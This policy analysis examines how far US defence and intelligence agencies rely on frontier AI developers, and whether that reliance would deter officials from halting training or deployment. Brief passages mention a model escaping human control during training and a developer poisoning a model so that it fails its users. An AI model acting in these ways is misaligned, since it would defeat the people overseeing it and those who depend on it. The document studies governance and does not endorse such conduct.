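# National-Security Reliance on Frontier AI Companies and Governments' Willingness to Halt Them

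## What it means for a government to halt an AI developer

A government halts an AI developer when it orders the company to stop training, releasing or serving a model. In the United States, the officials who could give that order belong to the executive branch, which also buys the companies' models for defence and intelligence work and wants American firms to stay ahead of China's. Any plan to slow AI through government action therefore needs both a law that permits the order and officials willing to give it.

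### The companies a halt would reach

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models, so a model can lose that status as better ones are released. The think tank names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders. It adds that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

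Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic level in late November, at about 174 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI earned $10 billion. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, concludes from figures like these that the field has narrowed to Anthropic and Google, which owns its own chips, cloud and distribution. Pejic gives little weight to Meta's Llama models or SpaceX's Grok. Parekh also sees a race between two companies, but they are Anthropic and OpenAI.

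Whichever list is right, it is short, so an order to halt one company would remove a large part of the American frontier. A long halt would also hurt the company, its shareholders and its computing suppliers financially. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November.

### Training halts, deployment halts and contract exclusions

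A training halt is an order to stop building a new model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, sketches a full version that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, monitor hardware to check that nobody uses chips for forbidden runs, and limit research that would let developers get around the threshold. Finished models stay on sale, so customers notice nothing at first. The halt hurts the developer, which has paid for chips and staff to build a model it may no longer build, and eventually hurts everyone who was counting on that model.

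A government could, for example, ban training runs that use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A developer could then keep selling every model it had already finished, but would have to drop any planned model that exceeded the limit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold, but only to require companies to report their plans and test results.

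A deployment halt is an order to stop offering a finished model to some or all users. It affects customers within hours and ends the developer's revenue from those users, but older models stay available and work on new ones continues. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

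A deployment halt leaves the model itself in existence. Withdrawing the product may be enough if the worry is that criminals will use it to break into computers. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophic risks could arise before any release: a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the developer's own staff could misuse it, or it could escape human control during training. A deployment halt does little about any of these unless the order also covers use inside the company. *The Closing Window* treats containment of a dangerous model that already exists as possibly unworkable, since it would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips. Not training the model would be far easier. People who fear development itself will therefore see a deployment halt as a partial measure at best.

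In a contract exclusion, a government refuses to buy from a developer or bars its contractors from doing so. The developer can still train models and serve other customers, but it loses government business, and the agencies that used its models have to find a replacement. Since February 2026, the Defense Department has been fighting to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers defence systems and is barred from defence work. Anthropic has continued to train and sell models, and it released Fable 5 to the public in June.

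These acts differ considerably as evidence about future halts. A department that drops one supplier can buy from another, but a training halt across the industry would leave it with no newer model from anyone. A deployment halt falls somewhere in between, because the government can exempt named users, who keep the model while everyone else loses it. If it exempts its own agencies, the halt doesn't show that it would give the model up. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Secretary exempted certain "trusted partners" of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exclusion and the deployment halt are easy to conflate because both hit Anthropic within a few months, and at least one senior official linked them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greeting the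 export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Governments can also ask a developer to limit a release, which works as long as the company believes an order could follow. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the administration's request, though no order compelled it to, and released the model broadly in July. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) still puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks, because the threat of immediate export controls backed the review process. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice.

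### Which officials hold the powers

Congress has passed no law for stopping AI systems, as Perez notes, and the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI does not specify who may order a deployment halted. Officials who want a halt must rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest inventory of these. Some of the rules it describes have since changed, but its main headings are still useful.

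The June order used export controls. The Commerce Secretary holds this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about chips bound for China and Russia. The regulations also count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such a letter can restrict what a developer shares with its own foreign employees.

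The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a President who has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad to regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the President could use this power to require American laboratories to undergo a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. The power is much better suited to restricting foreign sales than domestic training runs.

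The President also holds the powers of the Defense Production Act, and has delegated the main ordering powers to six federal agencies. The Act's first title lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government could use these powers to halt a developer indirectly, by ordering it to do something other than train a dangerous model or by allocating scarce chips only to companies that meet the government's conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more drastic version, in which a state-run AI project takes so much of the country's computing capacity that private frontier training effectively stops, and adds that experts dispute whether this is feasible. In the past, agencies have used the Act to increase production rather than stop it, for example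 to get more masks and ventilators made during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Act is also close to lapsing, and the power will end with it unless it is extended again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The stopgap funding law that carries such extensions took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

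Procurement law lets the President set buying policy for the whole government, and individual departments choose their suppliers within that policy. The Defense Department makes the supply chain risk designation. On their own, these powers support only contract exclusions. The Institute for Law & AI sees a way to extend them through a standard clause that forbids any federal contractor to release a sufficiently advanced model before a review has found it safe. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal money.

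Most of these are national-security powers or belong to officials with national-security duties. The clearest exception is the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission has reached settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data, but in 2024 the Institute saw little sign that it wanted a broader role in AI safety. Newer measures also give security agencies a role. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and reserved one of the determinations for the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports. A House bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic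 harm. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The people who would sign a halt work alongside the people who use the models. They answer to the same President, and a colleague may run an agency that would lose a tool it depends on. They may still act, and the June order came from the security side of government. Security officials probably learn of some dangers earlier than a consumer regulator would, and they have more influence in the White House when they raise them.

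### Legal power and willingness

A halt power is a government's legal authority to make a developer stop. Willingness to halt is the readiness of the officials who hold that power to use it when its conditions are met, and a government can have either without the other.

Perez gives an example from outside AI in which people had the authority and a working switch to stop a machine but didn't use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes, and two of them pulled at him briefly. None of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone may press without permission. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

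Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez identified a lack of either legal authority or technical capacity. Legislators can grant the authority and engineers can build the capacity, but an official who has both may still be unwilling to act.

A government that wants to halt a developer but lacks a clear power to do so seems to be less constrained than one might expect. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had for years told industry that remote use of software was not an export, and it had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In June it sent a letter that treated remote use as an export and AI models as controlled technology, and the models went offline the same day. This single episode, in which the halt lasted under three weeks, is weak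 evidence, but it suggests that the wording of the statutes may restrain officials less than their own preferences do, at least in the short run.

Work on restraining AI often focuses on whether governments are able to do it. *The Closing Window* says that governments have preserved the option to restrain AI if they could still impose sufficient restrictions should they come to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. That option is worth having, but a government might not use it. A minister or President could accept that a model is dangerous and still not order a halt, because the armed forces use the model every day or because a halt at home might let a Chinese developer take the lead.

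People who hope for a pause mechanism want an arrangement in which a trigger, meaning a condition stated in advance such as a failed safety test or a serious incident, leads to a halt. The United States has several statutes that might provide the legal authority for this. They remain in force even if one administration doesn't use them, and the next President may use them, as may the current one after a bad enough accident. But developers decide what to train based on what they expect current officials to do, so it is unclear whether a power those officials are unwilling to use counts as a pause mechanism.

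## How far the US security services rely on frontier AI companies

How much the armed forces and intelligence agencies would lose in a halt depends on how they use the models. Public evidence shows very wide use, but strong reliance in only a few places.

### Reliance, use and spending

A government relies on a frontier developer when it would lose all or part of a security function it values if the developer's models disappeared or stopped improving. The function might be identifying targets in drone video or keeping intruders off military networks. An agency would lose part of a function if, for instance, it had to go back to a slower method.

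The security services rely on an AI company to the extent that their work would suffer without it. Frequent use doesn't prove reliance, since a clerk who fills in travel forms with a chatbot every day could fill them in by hand if it vanished, with little harm to any security function. Spending is also a poor measure, because a department can pay billions for something that three other firms also sell and very little for a part that only one firm makes.

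How strongly a government relies on a model depends on how critical the function is, whether a substitute exists (such as a rival's model, older software or more staff), and the switching time, meaning how long an agency needs to replace one developer's model with another's in working systems. These factors need to be judged together. A model that helps to choose targets in a war is critical, but losing it would be a nuisance if the agency could install an equally good one in a day. If the installation took six months, the loss would be serious in wartime and perhaps tolerable in peacetime.

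A government can rely on one AI company, on the few leading companies as a group, or on their continued progress, and each kind of reliance makes it vulnerable to a different kind of halt. If the Pentagon relies on Anthropic alone, halting Anthropic would disrupt its work until engineers installed another model, such as OpenAI's. If it relies on the group, it could replace any one developer, but an order that took every frontier model out of service would end the work that depends on them. A halt to training would leave finished models in use, so the military would lose a function only if that function needs models that keep improving, for example because an adversary's models are improving too.

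### The 2025 contracts and the January 2026 strategy

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself. The contracts had two-year terms, according to Bowden (2025).

The ceiling limits what the department may buy, and it pays only for what it orders. A defence official would not say that summer whether the department had ordered anything yet, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its model weights. The Pentagon therefore could not simply keep running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, if the company cut it off.

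Defense Secretary Hegseth set out a much more ambitious plan on 9 January 2026, in a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how far a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth was addressing how fast the military should adopt models, not whether to halt a developer. But evidence of bad alignment is one of the likelier triggers for a halt, and the head of a major customer had decided in advance that delay was the greater danger.

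Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He directed that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" and that program managers build systems from parts that another firm could replace without the main contractor's help.

The order for replaceable parts should reduce reliance on any one company. The 30-day rule encourages reliance on continued progress, because it gets the department used to a steady supply of better models. The department does not yet depend on that supply, since a headquarters that wants this month's model could probably still do most of its work with last year's.

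### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The best evidence of reliance on a single company comes from the Maven Smart System, the military's main software for finding and striking targets, built mainly by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets for an analyst to check. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, using limits such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

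Claude was a late addition to Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks, and Claude then supplied all of Maven's language-model functions. A language model lets analysts query the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action.

Some of the best-known gains from Maven do not depend on Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Those exercises took place largely or wholly before Palantir's deal with Anthropic.

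CSIS also cites an estimate from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, Maven without a language model would run at a fifth of its full speed, which is still ten times faster than the methods it replaced. This is one person's estimate, and targeting depends on more than speed, but it suggests that losing Claude would slow Maven considerably without disabling it.

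On 27 February 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The next day the United States attacked Iran, and in the first 24 hours it used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Two people familiar with the operation confirmed that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it despite the ban, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. *The Washington Post* reported that most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day and would keep Claude until a replacement arrived, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

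Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later explained that the department could not just switch vendors because it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", a remark CSIS quotes, and because connecting another model to protected classified systems took a lot of work. He had a motive to stress the danger of relying on a single supplier, but no obvious motive to exaggerate how hard the President's ban would be to carry out.

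Based on these events, switching takes six months or more. In September the department expected to finish moving all its classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Late that month it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement (Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

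The military has also come to depend more on Maven itself. More than 20,000 people used it in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026. It now serves every combatant command and, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), which leaves the military fewer systems to fall back on. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. Much of this reliance is on Palantir, however, and an order against a frontier developer would leave Palantir's software and the computer-vision models running.

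### The classified agreements and NSPM-11

Anthropic had been the only frontier AI company approved for use on classified military systems, which made its contract terms unusually important. By mid-February 2026, the Pentagon had spent months pressing four AI developers to allow the military to use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

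OpenAI accepted the phrase on 27 February, but other terms in its contract qualify it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company serves the model only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software and can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Under an amendment of 2 March, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. A clause on lawful use therefore settles which missions the supplier has agreed to support, but does not give the customer a copy of the model or a way to run it without the supplier.

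The department expanded its group of AI suppliers on 1 May. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that agreed to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now runs xAI's Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The approval covers Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Google's contract gives it no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

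Not all eight suppliers offer a substitute for Claude. Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for chips. An agency that wanted a model of similar ability would mostly choose among OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and its engineers would still have to connect that model to its systems. Even so, the department had gone from one developer of such models on its classified networks to at least three in about two months.

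President Trump made this approach general policy on 5 June in a memorandum to the security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". They also had to revise their buying rules within 120 days to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to security staff.

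Trump also blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and told agencies to bring in models from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Michael had warned in March that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it failed the military, as Fortune (2026) reported. He therefore wanted "all of them", meaning every leading developer's models.

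NSPM-11 also implies that agencies rely on some companies they could not easily replace. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits, but an agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security makes the relationship necessary.

The memorandum shows what the President wants agencies to depend on, which is weaker evidence of reliance than a case where an agency lost access to a model and struggled. If agencies follow it, they will rely less on any one developer and more on the leading developers as a group. They will also plan around a regular supply of new models, which a long training halt would interrupt.

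### GenAI.mil and its two million users

Most military staff who use frontier models do so through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information. About 80,000 people in the department were using AI that December, and 1.5 million were by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September the department's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department has roughly three million military and civilian staff.

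The counts are not very consistent. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September another senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. The 1.7 million may have been out of date, since the department had already given that number in August and the two-million figure appeared the same week Mazol spoke. Half a million is probably the better estimate of how many people would notice within a day if the portal closed.

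Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the numbers come from officials promoting the portal. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the CDAO had since been renamed on Trump's orders and that experts were urging it to publish the kind of information it used to.

Most of the work on the portal seems to be ordinary. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project, who described routine, document-heavy tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting. Staff had also built more than 100,000 AI agents by April, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and some of those may be harder to give up than a chat window.

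For about nine months, Google was the only frontier supplier on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. Officials had promised at the launch that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, but Claude was not added because of the dispute with Anthropic, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Negotiations and security approvals may account for much of the delay. But if adding suppliers took nine months for unclassified office work, an agency should not expect to bring in an unfamiliar one quickly during an emergency.

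The portal could become more important. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. The department is also retiring some of its own tools. The CDAO is closing GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its data to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Staff will then have to search these documents with a commercial model or, more slowly, by hand.

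### What the contracts are worth to the companies

The Pentagon's direct payments to frontier developers are small compared with what the companies earn elsewhere. The Pentagon can pay each developer up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. If it spent the full amount evenly, it would supply about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 0.25 per cent of OpenAI's, based on the third-quarter revenues that Parekh gives.

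This comparison leaves out money that reaches developers through Palantir and the cloud companies, and the department did not say how much the May agreements were worth when it announced them. Even if the true total were ten times as large, it would be only 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue and 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's.

The government may therefore need these companies more than they need its money. Threatening to stop buying is a weak way to make a developer abandon a training run it expects to earn billions from. The supply chain risk designation has more force because it also makes the Pentagon's other suppliers remove the developer's models from their defence products, but the developer can still sell to most of the commercial market. If officials want a developer to stop training, they will probably have to order it to.

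### Three uses compared

The office assistant, targeting support and the search for software flaws score very differently on the three measures. These scores are rough judgements from public evidence, which is thinnest for the search for software flaws.

| Use | How critical | Substitutes | Switching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant on GenAI.mil | Low for most tasks | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the same portal | Probably hours or days, longer for custom agents |
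| Targeting support in Maven | High in wartime | None ready in February 2026, several developers since May | Six months or more |
| Finding software flaws | High | A few frontier models | Unknown |

The office assistant accounts for the biggest usage figures but little of the reliance on frontier AI companies. If Google withdrew Gemini, most users could switch to ChatGPT or Grok. If all three were withdrawn, staff would go back to working as they did in 2025, when the department functioned with a small fraction of today's users. A halt to training new models would hardly affect them, since existing models could summarise a contract just as well next year.

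The military relied heavily on one company for targeting during the first weeks of the Iran war. It had no other language model ready in Maven, and the work was urgent. The new agreements have reduced its reliance on any single developer, though by how much depends on whether the replacements work as well. They have not reduced its reliance on frontier developers as a group. A halt that withdrew every frontier model from every user would leave Maven with computer vision and human analysts. A halt to training new models would not affect Maven at first, because the military fought in Iran with existing models.

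Continued progress in AI probably matters most for finding flaws in software. An agency wants to find and repair a weakness before an attacker discovers it, so the value of its model depends partly on what the attacker's model can do. A model that is excellent this year may help much less once hostile governments have a better one. A long training halt that bound only American companies could therefore leave the agencies less able to do this work, even if they kept every model they had.

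Little is public about how security agencies do this work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that some federal leaders privately wanted Anthropic's models for cyber defence as well as warfighting, even after the ban. They believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. The National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model.

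Switching should be easier here than in Maven in one respect, because a model can examine code without a live connection to dozens of military data feeds. Rivals are also catching up in related work. In March, Michael praised Claude for coding and said that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was "coming up strong". An agency could test whether Codex finds the same flaws as Mythos by running both on the same code, but no agency has published such a comparison.

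## The argument that a government will not halt a supplier it needs

A commander who would lose a targeting tool has a reason to oppose the order that takes it away. Many people who doubt that a government would ever halt a frontier developer are generalising from cases like this. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. If a government relies on a developer, halting that developer removes a security function that the government values.
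2. The officials who decide on the halt bear that loss, and they bear it at once.
3. The harm that the halt would avert is uncertain, and it would fall on many people, most of whom have no say in the decision.
4. Officials give more weight to a certain and immediate loss of their own than to an uncertain harm to others.
5. Officials who rely on a developer will therefore delay a halt, narrow it or refuse it.

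A delayed or narrowed halt can still be very useful. If officials wait a month while an agency connects another developer's model, they may still prevent most of the harm. If they exempt the armed forces, the order still keeps the model away from criminals.

The claim that the harm falls on other people is weak for some dangers. If a model helps hostile hackers get into military networks, the Defense Department is among the first victims. Officials can also expect blame for a disaster they could have prevented. Armed forces do sometimes give up a capability at once to avoid an uncertain harm, as when they ground a whole fleet of aircraft after a crash. But by then the accident has already happened, and the dead are usually their own crews. An official who wanted to halt a developer because of a worrying test result would have no victims to cite.

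### How reliance affects the decision

The simplest reason a government would not halt a supplier it needs is that doing so would disrupt its own operations. The model would go offline, analysts would work more slowly, and commanders would complain the same day. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A government prepared to force a company to keep supplying it is unlikely to order the same company to stop, at least in the middle of a war.

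Reliance also gives the agency that uses the model a strong say in any decision to halt the supplier. When several departments discuss a halt, that agency can describe what it would lose, perhaps with classified examples that the others cannot easily challenge, while no agency specifically represents the people the halt would protect.

Procurement law has a partial remedy for this problem. Governments can debar a contractor (ban it from public contracts for a period) or suspend it while they investigate. *Suspension and Debarment* (Shaw and Totman, 2015) describes systems for making these decisions that are within or close to a defence ministry but at least partly independent of it. Shaw used to make these decisions for the US Air Force. The Commerce Secretary is also somewhat independent of the Pentagon, but answers to a President who has told the security agencies to adopt frontier models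 quickly.

Officials may also depend on the company for technical knowledge. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) points out that the Pentagon buys access to models while private companies control their training, testing and development. An official who wants to know whether a model has reached a trigger may have to ask the developer. The developer may also be the only one who can tell whether a smaller restriction would work or whether a repair has removed the danger, and it could use that position to argue for a narrower order. But it could also report a danger that officials would otherwise have missed, so this dependence doesn't always make a halt less likely.

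The company's bargaining power comes from its ability to withdraw what it supplies. *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions* (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025) reported that when President Trump threatened SpaceX's federal contracts in 2025, Elon Musk threatened to decommission the Dragon spacecraft, which carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station. Such a threat has little force against an order to withdraw every model, because the order would end the supply anyway. It matters more when the government wants to forbid a new training run but keep using the finished models.

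Companies can also appeal to legislators when officials want to drop them. In May 2025 the White House proposed to wind down NASA's Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule after three flights. Lobbyists for contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin went to Congress, and by July Senator Ted Cruz was leading a push to restore about $6.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The next budget proposal had no firm end date. The White House had been willing to do without the rocket, so reliance doesn't explain this retreat very well, and jobs in Texas, Cruz's state, probably explain more of it.

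### Lindblom on the power of business

In a 1982 article, summarised in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business can restrain governments without lobbying them. A government in a market economy has to induce people to invest and hire because it cannot compel them. Many reforms therefore bring on their own punishment, such as unemployment or a sluggish economy. No party promises to double the minimum wage overnight, because its leaders can foresee how employers would respond.

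Halting a leading AI developer would set off punishments of this kind. Investors would sell shares, and computing suppliers would lose orders. Officials can foresee this, so they might drop the idea before anyone from the company contacts them.

If Lindblom's argument is right, officials would have a strong economic reason not to order a halt even if the government ended every defence contract and bought nothing from the developer. Relying on the developer for defence adds a security reason. But as Farrelly notes, Lindblom was describing a pressure that holds back change without stopping it completely. Governments do sometimes impose rules that cost business a great deal.

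Lindblom thought governments might get around this problem by buying the cooperation of other industries, as they do with weapons makers, which accept close government control in return for assured profits. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agreed that defence firms accept a lot of control, but thought many do so because they have no other customers. Companies that can earn money elsewhere are much harder to win over. When the US Atomic Energy Commission offered firms assured profits to build experimental plants in the early years of nuclear power, only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm.

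Frontier developers resemble those reluctant firms. They earn so little from the Pentagon that officials could not buy their consent to a long training halt for anything close to what the Pentagon pays them now.

### A worked example

Suppose officials order a halt only if the harm they expect it to avert is greater than its total cost:

(probability of harm) × (harm) × (share averted) > security cost + economic cost + political cost

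The following numbers are illustrative. Officials see a 5 per cent chance that criminals will use a new model in cyberattacks that do $400 billion of damage. They think a halt would avert half of that damage, since the attackers might do the rest with a rival's model. The expected benefit of a halt is therefore 0.05 × $400 billion × 0.5, or $10 billion. The halt would cost the economy $5 billion, and officials would treat the political harm as equivalent to another $2 billion.

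Losing the model costs the security agencies $1 billion if they hardly use it and $6 billion if they rely on it. Exempting the agencies from the halt brings the security cost back to $1 billion, because they keep the model. But thieves could then steal it from a government system, which makes the halt slightly less protective and lowers the share averted to 45 per cent.

| Case | Expected benefit | Total cost | Decision |
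|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies hardly use the model | $10 billion | $8 billion | Halt |
| Agencies rely on it | $10 billion | $13 billion | No halt |
| Agencies rely on it and get an exemption | $9 billion | $8 billion | Halt |

The exemption works here because the danger comes from people outside government. If officials feared that the model would escape human control, the agencies' own use would be part of the danger. An exemption might then cut the share of harm averted to 30 per cent and the benefit to $6 billion, which is less than the cost.

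With these costs, officials who don't rely on the model would halt it once the probability of harm passed 4 per cent, while officials who rely on it would wait until the probability passed 6.5 per cent. Reliance changes the decision only between those two figures. At 1 per cent neither group would act, and at 20 per cent both would. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points, so officials who want to keep the model can settle on a low estimate in good faith.

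A government's refusal to halt a supplier does not prove that reliance was the cause. Officials who count only half of the harm, because it falls on other people, would value the benefit of a halt at $5 billion and refuse it even if their agencies never used the model.

The cost of a halt can also fall after a public disaster, because voters may punish officials for doing nothing. The political cost then becomes a benefit. If that benefit is worth $4 billion, the total cost to the government that relies on the model falls to $7 billion, and it orders the halt. Switching to another developer's model also lowers the cost, but an agency that needs six months to switch has a reason to ask for a six-month delay, and the public bears the risk in the meantime.

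### Whether the argument applies to a training halt

So far the argument has concerned a model already in use. Its first step fails for a training halt, which leaves existing models running and so removes no security function at first. The military's use of Claude in Iran is good evidence that withdrawing Claude would have harmed military operations, but on its own it is very weak evidence about whether the government would stop Anthropic from training a successor.

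Defenders of the argument can reply that the military also relies on having the newest model. The Pentagon's January strategy, with its 30-day rule for new models, reflects what Tillipman calls a "speed first" position. Dees describes a strategic competition in which each side improves its systems every few weeks. A general who sees the competition this way would regard a year without improvements as a loss of capability.

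American forces thought this way long before AI. McNaugher found that the services put technical sophistication ahead of cost and often set requirements at or beyond the limits of existing technology. Soviet and many European forces were more comfortable improving the systems they had. The American services developed their habit in the 1950s, when they feared the Soviet Union, Congress funded them generously, and inventiveness seemed to be the country's one great advantage.

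This reply shows that officials want new models, but not that they would lose a function without them. Still, officials act on the costs they perceive. In the worked example, the benefits of a training halt with a security cost of $1 billion exceed its total costs by $2 billion, so officials who valued the coming models at more than that $2 billion would refuse the halt. They would struggle to justify that figure for office work, but perhaps not for finding software flaws, where an old model's value depends largely on what China's developers would do during the halt.

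The timing of the loss counts against the reply. Any loss to the military from a training halt would come months or years later, when the officials who ordered the halt may have left. If officials care most about immediate and certain losses, as the argument assumes, they should find it easier to halt training than to withdraw a model in daily use.

However, a long training halt could also put the existing models at risk. Without a copy of the weights, the military can use Claude only while Anthropic can afford to keep supplying it. A developer with huge computing commitments and nothing new to sell might run out of money, and the government would then have to rescue the company or lose access to the model.

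### The suspension of Boeing, 2003–2005

On 24 July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units from new government contracts. Boeing had possessed thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during a 1998 competition to launch government satellites, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). The Air Force also moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed, leaving Boeing with 12 instead of 19 and Lockheed with 14 instead of 7. Boeing and Lockheed were the only two companies in the launch programme, so the Air Force was punishing a supplier it needed.

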